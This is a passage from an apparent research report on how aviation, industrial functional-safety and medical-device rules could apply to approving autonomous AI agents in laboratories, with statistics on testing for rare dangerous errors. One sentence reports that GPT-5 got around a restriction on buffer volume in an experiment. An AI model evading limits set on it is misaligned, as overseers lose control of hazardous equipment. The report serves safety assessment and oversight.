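| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

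Rabanser and colleagues describe SIL 4 as requiring a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000. That is the strict end of the SIL 4 range for failures per demand, and a function can qualify with any probability below 1 in 10,000.

The per-demand figures apply when a function has to act no more than once a year. If the cloud laboratory's agent just meets its limit, it makes a dangerous error about once every two years, and the safeguards miss one in 50. A single safety function with that miss rate would be in the SIL 1 range. The illustrative agent that makes one dangerous error in 4,800 runs would need the safeguards to act about four times a year, so the laboratory would have to use the hourly figures.

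The probabilities mainly describe random hardware failures. For software, IEC 61508, much like DO-178C, prescribes development methods that become stricter at higher levels. It also accepts a good record of past use as evidence, but only for the same component under similar conditions. Such a record would be hard to build for a language model that receives regular updates.

IEC 61511 requires the safety system to be separate enough from the ordinary control system that a failure in one does not disable the other. If both systems rely on the same temperature sensor and it reads too low, the control system can overheat a reactor while the safety system fails to cut the power.

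The standard also limits how reliable a plant may assume an ordinary control system to be, meaning one not built to the standard. If the system's failure could start an accident, the plant must assume that such failures happen at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the system is meant to prevent accidents that start elsewhere, the plant may assume that it reduces their number by at most a factor of ten.

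An agent is analogous to an ordinary control system, since it directs the equipment and nobody built it to a safety standard. A laboratory that ran all year could then claim a rate no lower than one dangerous agent error in 11 years. At 20,000 runs a year, that is about one in 230,000 runs. The cloud laboratory needs only one in 40,000, so it could still approve an agent under this limit if it had evidence for that rate.

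If the laboratory's two safeguards always failed together, the agent would have to be about seven times as reliable, with no more than one dangerous error in 280,000 runs. No one can claim that level of reliability under the cap, so the laboratory would need another independent safeguard, however well the agent had done in tests.

The second cap would limit the credit for having one agent check another's plans to a tenfold reduction in errors at most. ASEP, the simplified method for estimating human error, uses the same figure for a human check. The laboratory should claim much less if both agents used the same model.

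The analogy has several weaknesses. Ordinary control systems have decades of plant experience, while agents have very little. Many control system failures, such as a stuck valve, have little to do with how dangerous the current task is, but an agent is more likely to go wrong on unfamiliar work, which may also be the most hazardous. An agent can also get around a restriction, as GPT-5 did with the buffer volume at Ginkgo. Even a tenfold credit could be too generous for unfamiliar tasks.

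An hourly cap also suits agents poorly, because their errors depend on the number of runs. If the cloud laboratory expanded to 200,000 runs a year, the same cap would let it claim a rate as low as one dangerous error in 2.3 million runs, with no better evidence than before. A cap per run would avoid this.

On the other hand, the cap could be too strict for a very good agent. A chemical company can avoid the cap by building its control system to the safety standard, but there is no comparable option for a language model. An agent can also be tested on thousands of plans before it uses any equipment, which is harder to do for a refinery. A laboratory could reasonably start with a cap and raise it only for kinds of work on which the agent has a large test record.

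### Machine learning under the current rules

As of late 2026, neither aviation nor the functional-safety standards had an established way to approve a language model for a function where its mistakes could kill someone. EASA has gone furthest toward general rules. It distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that makes decisions or acts under human oversight (Level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time (Level 3). An agent that runs a series of experiments unsupervised would be at Level 3.

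EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning, and EASA plans to add generative AI later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued a second proposal, which would apply the rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA also released a draft concept paper in June that explores Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A concept paper is only guidance, so European aviation still has no finished rule for systems that operate without human supervision.

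The technical standard for machine learning in aviation is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing it jointly, as ARP6983 and ED-324. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the standard missed its June 2026 publication target. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of December 31.

The first edition, when it appears, will probably exclude the laboratory agents discussed here. The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in 2025 covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers usually refine language models with reinforcement learning, which a later edition is due to address. The draft also stops at Level C, so nobody could use it for a function whose failure might kill someone. The committee chose these restrictions to limit the risk from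 a new technology while engineers gained experience with it.

Functional-safety bodies have also been cautious about AI. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above. In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first, extra methods can make up for the gaps in the second, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. A language model that plans open-ended experiments probably belongs in the third class today.

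TR 5469 also separates AI that carries out a safety function from AI that only affects one indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. If a laboratory's safeguards are independent of its agent, the agent would fall into the second category, which is much easier to justify. As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements, but the committee later began work on a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would include them.

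Carmakers have a similar document, ISO/PAS 8800, which extends existing vehicle safety standards to AI. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain that the older standard, ISO 26262, rates a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how controllable it is. An error by a lab agent working without sign-off is less controllable if nobody is present to stop a bad run, so it should get a stricter rating than the same error under supervision.

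European law on AI in machines has become less settled. The opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes how the EU took machinery and its AI safety components out of the high-risk rules that apply directly under the AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write replacement safeguards into the machinery rules. Those rules exempt machines built for research and for temporary use in laboratories, but a permanent robotic laboratory would probably not qualify for the exemption.

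### What laboratories can borrow

The design rules transfer best to laboratories, because a laboratory can check them without waiting for failures. It can check each hazard to see whether one agent error could lead to a Class 5 event, such as infectious material leaving in ordinary waste. It can also check whether the agent has write access to the records, sensors or software that the safeguards depend on. These checks would suit a laboratory with one robot or a hundred.

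The numerical targets transfer less well. Nearly identical copies of an airliner type fly millions of hours, while the cloud laboratory completes 20,000 runs a year on a set of instruments that may exist nowhere else. Such a laboratory could never verify that its agent met a target of one failure per billion hours.

Laboratories that use the same model could pool their records, which would make them more like a fleet. This would help with errors that come from the model, such as confusing two pathogens with similar names, but not with errors from a badly calibrated local instrument. The laboratories would also have to report how much work their agents do. Pan and colleagues note that counts of AI incidents rarely come with a measure of use, such as task-hours or tool calls, so nobody can convert them into rates.

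Safety rules are harder to apply when an agent's tasks change. When a manufacturer modifies a certified airplane, it must at least check that the earlier safety assessment still holds. Pan and colleagues apply the same principle to AI, and recommend retesting whatever a new prompt, model, tool or workflow affects. If each revision counted as a modification, this would be unworkable for an agent that revises its procedure after every run. A laboratory would have to decide in advance which changes matter for safety. A new inactivation step does, but a new sugar concentration probably does not.

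Aviation also has a system for learning from accidents, which laboratories still lack. National bodies independent of the airline and manufacturer investigate crashes and publish their findings. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash. The Concorde figures have lasted because decades of service let regulators check whether the method worked. Laboratories have no shared investigator, so if one laboratory underestimates how often its safeguards fail, others may repeat the mistake.

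An investigator would also need good records. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognize a person and leaves no record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. A laboratory can avoid a similar problem by keeping the agent's plan, the exact model version, the commands and the sensor readings for every run, even if no investigative body exists yet.

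For new systems without enough data, the FAA recommends starting with extra caution and relaxing it as evidence from service accumulates, for example by lengthening the time between inspections. A laboratory could at first have someone check the log of every hazardous run for missed safety steps, then check only a sample once the agent had a track record on that kind of work.

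## How do medical devices and clinical laboratories earn permission to act without a clinician?

In American primary care clinics, an AI system can already screen patients for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. Clinical laboratories use simpler software to release test results that nobody has reviewed. Neither use requires a failure rate anywhere near as low as aviation's. In the trial that led to its authorization, the eye test missed about one in eight patients who had the disease.

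### Standards that leave the limit to the maker

Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, the maker sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to defend them to regulators. The standard has no equivalent of the FAA's table of permitted probabilities. The maker lists the hazards, estimates how severe and how likely each harm is, and reduces the risks, preferably through safer design, then through protective measures, and only as a last resort through warnings. Any remaining risk must meet the maker's criteria or be outweighed by the medical benefit. Once the device is on sale, the maker must keep collecting information about problems and revise the assessment.

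ISO 14971's guidance splits the probability of harm into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it hurts someone. Multiplying the two is much like multiplying the cloud laboratory's error rate, *p*, by the chance that an error causes harm, *h*. If nobody can estimate the probability of harm, the manufacturer has to judge the risk by the possible consequences.

Letting device makers set their own risk limits makes sense for products as different as thermometers and heart pumps, since a dying patient may reasonably accept a risk that someone with a mild fever would not. A research laboratory could also set its own limit, but there is less reason to trust its choice. People nearby would bear the risk without getting any treatment in return, and often no regulator will examine the laboratory's criteria.

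Under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, the maker classifies a program by assuming it will fail and considering the worst harm that could follow, without estimating a failure rate.

| Class | Worst harm if the software fails | What the developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury, or no unacceptable risk | Write requirements, test against them and track faults |
| B | An injury that is not serious | Also document the software's structure and check its parts |
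| C | Death or serious injury | Also document the detailed design of every part |

Protection outside the software can lower the class. For example, if a mechanical valve limits the flow from a drug pump, a software fault may no longer be able to cause a fatal overdose. The assumption that the software will certainly fail is meant only for choosing the class, but it's also a useful test of how much a laboratory relies on its agent. If every one of the cloud laboratory's 20,000 runs a year contained a dangerous error, its safeguards would have to stop all but one in 2 million. They let through one in 50, so the laboratory depends heavily on the agent being right.

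Makers of autonomous diagnostic AI use both standards. Both are among the technical standards listed for AEYE-DS, an eye test cleared in the United States in 2022, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes regulatory records.

### The eye test of 2018

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first medical AI system that could give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as doctors recommend, so a test in an ordinary clinic could find disease that would otherwise go unnoticed.

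Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the trial behind the decision. In the first seven months of 2017, they enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care practices. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye got four hours of training and took two pictures of each eye. The software then reported that the patient had more than mild retinopathy, that the patient did not, or that the images were too poor to judge. Certified photographers also took wider, stereoscopic pictures with a different camera, and three expert readers graded these without seeing the software's result.

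The company that made the system also paid for the trial, so it hired an outside firm to lock the software and withhold the results from the company until the data were final. A laboratory that tests its own agent has a similar conflict of interest and could use the same arrangement.

The team discussed the performance goals with the FDA and fixed them in advance.

| Measure | Level the trial had to rule out | Goal | Result, with 95% confidence interval |
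|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients detected | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity, the share of other patients correctly cleared | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The observed sensitivity exceeded the 85 percent goal, but its confidence interval extends below 85 percent, so the trial did not establish that the true sensitivity was that high. It only ruled out a sensitivity of 75 percent or less. A laboratory that sets a maximum error rate should say in advance whether the observed rate or its confidence bound has to meet that limit.

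The main analysis covered 819 patients. Of the rest, 40 had no complete expert grading, and the software could not judge the images of another 33. As a check, the team assumed that the software was wrong about all 40 ungraded patients. Sensitivity fell to 80.7 percent, still high enough to rule out a true sensitivity of 75 percent. A laboratory could likewise count runs with missing logs as errors and check whether the agent still passes.

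The software missed 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease, but only one of the 38 whose photographs showed a threat to their vision. When the experts also used a scan that reveals swelling in the retina, they identified 51 patients with vision-threatening disease, and the software missed four of them. Most of the missed cases were therefore less urgent, and a later screening might catch them. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly detected 33 to 73 percent of cases by the same grading scale. Those doctors saw different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it helps explain why a test that misses one case in eight was worth authorizing.

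An almost identical version of the software had detected 97 percent of cases in a set of laboratory images. The miss rate in the clinics was about four times as high. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to novice photographers, a more thorough reference standard and a less selective sample of patients. Likewise, an agent tested only on written protocols could easily perform worse with worn pipettes and badly labelled tubes.

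The FDA permitted the system only for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera, according to the agency's summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. The labelling must warn that the system does not screen for glaucoma or other diseases. If the system gives no result, clinic staff must retest the patient immediately or refer them to an eye specialist. The maker also had to provide training and a protocol for deciding which software changes would need a new submission.

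### What regulators have authorized since

The FDA has since cleared several more autonomous eye tests, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. In 2024 AEYE-DS became the first fully autonomous system cleared for use with a handheld camera, its maker announced in Retinal Physician's *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening*. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective trials of that system in more than 1,200 patients. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for its results by contract, an arrangement the retinal care review calls exceptional. This gives the company a direct financial reason to prevent errors whose consequences might otherwise fall on doctors and patients.

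In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports some screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist's review, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026). A false "normal" could delay treatment for cancer, so the software has to be especially reliable on the cases it clears alone.

Most AI devices reach the market with much less evidence than IDx-DR had. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) reports that only 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and that three had studies of outcomes such as death or illness. Many cleared devices only assist a clinician, which may justify less testing. But a laboratory that cites medical AI as a precedent should say whether it means the 2018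 IDx-DR trial or the weaker evidence behind most devices.

### Test results that nobody reads before release

The closest precedent for unsupervised laboratory work is autoverification. When an analyzer finishes a blood test, a technologist traditionally checks the result before the doctor sees it. With autoverification, software checks each result against written rules, releases those that pass and holds the rest for a person.

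| Rule | What the software checks | A possible reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Whether the result is within set limits | Severe illness or a faulty measurement |
| Change from earlier results, or "delta check" | How far the result is from the patient's last one | Two patients' samples were swapped |
| Instrument flags | Whether the analyzer reported a problem | The sample had clotted |
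| Quality control | Whether the analyzer measured a known sample correctly | The instrument has drifted |
| Consistency | Whether several results make sense together | An additive from another tube contaminated the sample |

*Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* used the first four kinds of rule, along with a check for critical values that need urgent attention. The consistency rules in *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* check for contaminated, clotted and delayed samples. A person should review any result that fails a rule, though the result may still be correct.

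The share of results released depends on whether laboratories count individual tests or whole samples. The coagulation system passed more than 90 percent of tests but only 79 percent of samples, because one failed test holds back the whole sample. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, which studied a busier mix of tests, reported that 71 percent of tests passed but only 21 percent of tubes. If five tests each had a 71 percent chance of passing and were independent, all five would pass in about 18 percent of tubes. A laboratory that applied similar rules to every step of an agent's long plan might hold back most plans even though most steps looked normal.

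Loosening the rules releases more results but can also release more errors. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes revised rules that increased pass rates at 20 laboratories by 19 to 51 percent, though one laboratory still released only 43 percent of its reports. A high pass rate saves staff time, but it is evidence of safety only if someone also checks the released results.

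### How laboratories validate the rules

*Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Chinese laboratory company KingMed validated its autoverification software. The software had 25,487 rules and checked about 250,000 reports a day, of which it released about 80,000 automatically. Staff first validated each rule and then the complete set of rules for each test.

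A new rule starts with the label "pending verification". When it applies to a real result, a technologist checks whether it worked as intended. For example, one rule was meant to hold any result of 5 mg/L or more for C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation), and the technologist confirmed that it let a result of 1.8 pass. The staff deleted 51 of the 833 rules for 30 tests, or about 6 percent, because they did not work properly. Nearly two-thirds of these failures came from human mistakes, such as typing a word in the wrong letter case, which stopped the rule from ever raising a warning.

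Rules that work individually can still leave gaps, so in the second stage the software marks each report as passed or held, but a person still releases it. Each passed report that the person leaves unchanged adds one to a running count, and automatic release can begin when the count reaches a target, such as 3,000 or 5,000. If the person corrects a passed report because a rule was missing, faulty or badly set, the count returns to zero and automatic release stops. Six of the 30 tests needed changes at this stage. The rules for cortisol, a hormone whose level varies through the day, did not account for when staff took the sample.

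The reset is a good model for supervised trials of an agent, because it prevents a laboratory from excusing a serious error by pointing to a long good record. But automation bias probably inflates the KingMed count, because the technologist sees the software's result, in green or red, before making a decision.

China's recommended national standard requires validation for at least three months, 50,000 released reports, or both, covering every test and sample type. Laboratories must then recheck the system each year for at least ten working days, 5,000 reports, or both. At KingMed, staff cannot edit an existing rule; they must delete it and write a new one, which then goes through verification again. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* advise laboratories to set the pass criteria in advance, test every rule, and block the release of patient results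 during testing.

Jin and colleagues report that KingMed released more than 3.5 million reports automatically after 2019 without a clinical complaint. That record is encouraging, but a patient with a plausible wrong result may never know to complain. If a laboratory swapped samples from two healthy people, both sets of results could pass every rule. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* checked for such errors directly. During a trial run, two senior technologists reviewed 151 of the 4,540 results that had passed and found none that the software should have held. But even if one passed result in 100 had been wrong, a sample that small would have had about a one in five chance of containing no errors.

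An agent's plans are harder to validate than autoverified test results. People can read every autoverification rule and test it separately, which they cannot do with a language model. A blood test also produces a number that software can compare with thousands of earlier ones, but a new experimental plan may have no close match. Autoverification is therefore a better template for the software that checks an agent than for the agent. Such software could approve familiar plans that use harmless materials and send anything unusual to a person.

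### Approving changes before they happen

The FDA uses predetermined change control plans because AI models improve quickly and a full review of every update would be slow. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, sets the pass criteria, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can later release an update without another review if the update falls within the plan and passes the tests.

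The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and about 10 percent of the AI devices cleared in 2025 had one, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. Imaging Technology News (2025) gives the example of ArteraAI Prostate, which analyzes digitized prostate tissue. Its maker may add new slide scanner models after validating that the software works with them.

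Changes outside such a plan can require much more evidence. The company behind IDx-DR developed a version for a handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new prospective study the company ran for that version at eight primary care practices in 2023.

Change control plans work best when the maker knows what will change. A laboratory that rents a language model may know that a new version is available but not what changed. It would then have to retest the agent's safety across the whole operating envelope, even if it had approved the test and pass mark in advance.

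### Europe's draft rules for drug factories

Drug manufacturing is closer to laboratory work than eye screening is, and Europe's proposed rules for it are much stricter about language models. In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, published *Annex 22*, a draft addition on AI to their guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). It covers models that could directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. The draft says that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications." They may do less critical work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that their output is suitable.

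The draft requires the models it allows to perform at least as well as the process they replace. A factory therefore first has to measure how well its people do the job, which research laboratories have rarely done. Test data must cover rare variations as well as common ones, and the people who train the model must not have access to the test data. The factory also has to consider retesting after any change to the model, the system around it or the process, and justify any decision not to retest.

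If a person makes the final decision, the factory may test the model less, but it must monitor the person's performance as it would for any other manual process. A case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* shows why. A drug company used AI to grade the seriousness of manufacturing problems, and its quality team approved each grade. Each decision looked reasonable on its own, but a periodic review comparing sites found that one site's problems were never graded high-risk. The model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile", which rarely came up at a packaging site. A laboratory that checks an agent's plans one at a time could miss the same kind of pattern.

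The draft annex's ban on language models may not make it into the final version. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reports that the draft drew about 1,300 comments and that industry representatives asked for a way to use generative AI in critical work under a risk-based framework. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* says the agency held a workshop in the summer of 2026 on whether guardrails could make such use acceptable. The agency asked experts, among other things, whether some critical decisions would remain unsuitable under any combination of guardrails and human oversight. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) gives early 2027 as the planned publication date. As of early November 2026 the annex was still a draft, so the ban was not binding, but it had not been withdrawn.

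Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that dropping the ban would make little difference, because language models could not meet the other requirements. Nobody outside the developer knows what was in the training data, a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and its stated confidence does not reliably indicate how likely it is to be right. The training data problem seems solvable, since a factory could write new test cases after the model is finished, and the draft accepts test data collected that way. The other two problems are harder, and Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents were not reliably better at identifying their own wrong answers.

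### A narrow license for a changing laboratory

IDx-DR answers one question about one kind of image, and experts can grade its answers against an accepted standard. Research laboratories, however, change tasks from week to week. If the cloud laboratory divided its 20,000 runs a year evenly among 50 kinds of work, each kind would get 400 runs. A trial of one kind with 819 usable runs, to match the 819 patients in the eye trial, would take about two years, and the scientists might have moved on to other work by then.

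Clinicians also remain involved after the medical systems report a result. An eye specialist examines patients who test positive before treating them, and a doctor who receives an odd blood result can order another test. By contrast, a laboratory agent that sends a live virus to an open bench may expose someone before anybody sees its output. Helleckes, Putz and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, expect laboratories that grow cells to make drugs and chemicals to combine automated core processes with human oversight. They recommend a human checkpoint whenever a measurement falls outside its expected range. They add that the failure rates of AI tools for planning and troubleshooting experiments, and the oversight these tools need in production, "remain unclear".

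An agent could get a narrow license even in a changing research program, because the hazardous steps may change less often than the scientific questions. Biosafety specialists can usually tell whether a plan inactivates a virus correctly, even though nobody knows the result of a new experiment in advance. A laboratory could test an agent on one inactivation method, for one virus, in volumes of up to a milliliter, and approve it to perform that step in many different studies. The agent would need a new test before it handled a larger volume, but not each time a scientist wanted to measure a different protein.

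## How many error-free runs show that dangerous errors are rare?

An agent that makes a dangerous error once in 100 runs has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 runs without one. A laboratory that sees 300 clean runs with one inactivation method can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100. It would need far more runs to be as confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and verifying the limits that hazardous work requires would soon take an impractical number of runs.

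### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in a proportion *p* of its runs, and an error in one run makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Its chance of completing *n* runs without a dangerous error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent confidence bound is the error rate at which this chance is only 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

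The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. The bound is therefore

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

To show that dangerous errors are rare enough, an error-free test must be long enough that an agent with exactly the highest acceptable error rate would make three such errors on average. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

An agent can also make an error and still pass, but only in a longer test, because the bound rises to 4.7/*n* after one error and 6.3/*n* after two.

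| Maximum error rate | Runs needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors | Time for the error-free test at 20,000 runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 | 5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 18 months |
| 1 in 40,000 | 120,000 | 190,000 | 250,000 | 6 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 | 15 years |
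| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 150 years |

The hypothetical cloud laboratory can accept 1 dangerous error in 40,000 runs. It would need about 120,000 error-free runs to show that its agent met this limit, which would take six years. A single error would extend the test to nine and a half years.

Doing more experiments each year would not shorten the test. If the laboratory expanded to 200,000 runs a year, it would finish 120,000 in about seven months, but its limit would also become ten times stricter, so the test would still take six years. However many runs the laboratory does each year, the test takes 3*h*/*T* years, where *h* is the chance that a dangerous error causes a serious exposure and *T* is the number of exposures the laboratory tolerates each year. To finish sooner, the laboratory would have to improve its safeguards, tolerate more harm or pool its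 records with other laboratories that use the same agent.

Many agents that are safe enough would fail the test. An agent with half the maximum acceptable error rate, or one dangerous error in 80,000 runs, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 120,000 runs without a dangerous error. An agent with a tenth of the maximum rate has a 74 percent chance.

A laboratory can also weaken the test by repeating it. KingMed resets its count of clean blood-test reports to zero after an error, which works well if staff fix the fault each time. But suppose a laboratory requires 3,000 clean runs in a row and restarts the count after each error without improving the agent. An agent that makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 runs has only a 5 percent chance of passing on any one attempt, but it would eventually pass, after about 19,000 runs on average. The laboratory should set the length of the test and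 the number of permitted errors in advance, and report every attempt.

As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95 percent confidence means that a system worse than the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of a clean test. If developers submitted 100 agents that were all just over the limit, about five would pass despite being too dangerous. The confidence level is therefore not the chance that a particular agent is safe. To work out that chance, the laboratory would also have to judge how likely the agent was to be safe before the test.

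The 95 percent confidence level is a convention. Carmakers sometimes accept 50 percent for vehicle components. The cloud laboratory's test would shorten to about 17 months at 50 percent confidence and take more than nine years at 99 percent.

### Two flawed plates

Under this rule, the GPT-5 experiment at Ginkgo also establishes little. It had two flawed designs in 480 plates, a rate of 0.4 percent, but the 95 percent upper bound is 6.3/480, or about 1.3 percent (one flawed plate in 76).

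Even that bound treats all 480 plates as trials of one system, but Smith and colleagues changed the system as they went. They tightened the schema after finding the buffer error. From the fourth round on, they also gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, data analysis software and much more information about earlier plates. These changes may well have made GPT-5 more reliable, but it designed only 238 plates under the later conditions. If a laboratory used only those plates to decide whether to approve the later arrangement, the upper bound would be 1.3 percent with neither flawed plate among them and 2.6 percent with both.

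A run is useful evidence about dangerous errors only if the agent could have made one and someone would have noticed. None of the 480 plates contained a dangerous error, but the wells would have held little that could hurt anyone, whatever GPT-5 put in them. The rule of three therefore can't be used to conclude that GPT-5 makes dangerous errors in fewer than 1 in 160 designs.

### Limits too strict to test

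Engineers faced the same problem with safety-critical software more than 30 years ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what someone could conclude from a period without failures if they began with almost no idea of the failure rate. If the system has run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing, its chance of running for a further time *t* without failing is

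*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would already need to have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of this kind, such as aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, had prompted the earlier paper.

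The formula also applies to runs. After six clean years, it would give the cloud laboratory's agent about an 86 percent chance of another clean year.

Fixing faults during the test does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. Total testing time was almost 12 times as long by the 130th failure as by the 40th, but the average time to the next failure had risen less than fourfold. Common faults appear early, so those that remain are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. An agent's developers will probably also make rapid progress against frequent errors and very slow progress against rare ones.

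In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated the average wait for a single failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The wait would be more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, its strictest level, but also recognizes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

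The cloud laboratory's limit is much looser than aviation's. One dangerous error in 40,000 runs is one every two years, or about every 17,500 hours, which Butler and Finelli class as moderate reliability. Testing this limit would be slow but possible. If the laboratory worked with a virus that spreads between people, however, its limit would be one dangerous error in 4 million runs, and it would need 12 million clean runs, which would take 600 years.

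Even the six-year test is long enough only if the laboratory's safeguards stop 49 out of 50 dangerous errors. The laboratory mainly wants to prevent serious exposures, which it tolerates once in 2 million runs. Showing directly that exposures are this rare would take 6 million runs without one, or 300 years. The laboratory could check the safeguards separately by planting errors. If they caught all of about 150 planted errors, it would have 95 percent confidence that they stop at least 49 out of 50.

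Multiplying the two results is valid only if the safeguards stop the agent's real errors as often as they stop planted ones. Butler and Finelli show how hard it can be to detect a link between failures. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the failures were independent. In one experiment, researchers gave a million inputs to 27 separately written versions of the same program, and versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

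Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, their million-year wait falls to 16 days. A laboratory agent partly fits this exception. It may write a plan in minutes that its robots need hours to carry out, and many copies of the agent can write plans at once. A laboratory could collect 120,000 test plans long before it could run them.

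But someone also has to decide whether each plan is safe. At ten minutes a plan, that would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years for one full-time specialist. Software could check some of the plans, but testing only the plans would miss errors the agent makes during a run.

### What 271 million driverless miles can support

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which used the formula behind the rule of three to work out how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars had no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

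Showing that the cars were better than people would take much longer, especially if the improvement was small.

| What the test would show | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Injury rate no higher than human drivers', with no injuries in the test | 3.9 million |
| Death rate no higher than human drivers', with no deaths in the test | 275 million |
| Death rate to within 20 percent of its true value | 8.8 billion |
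| Death rate 20 percent lower than human drivers' | 11 billion |
| Death rate 5 percent lower than human drivers' | 215 billion |

The last two figures also require the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

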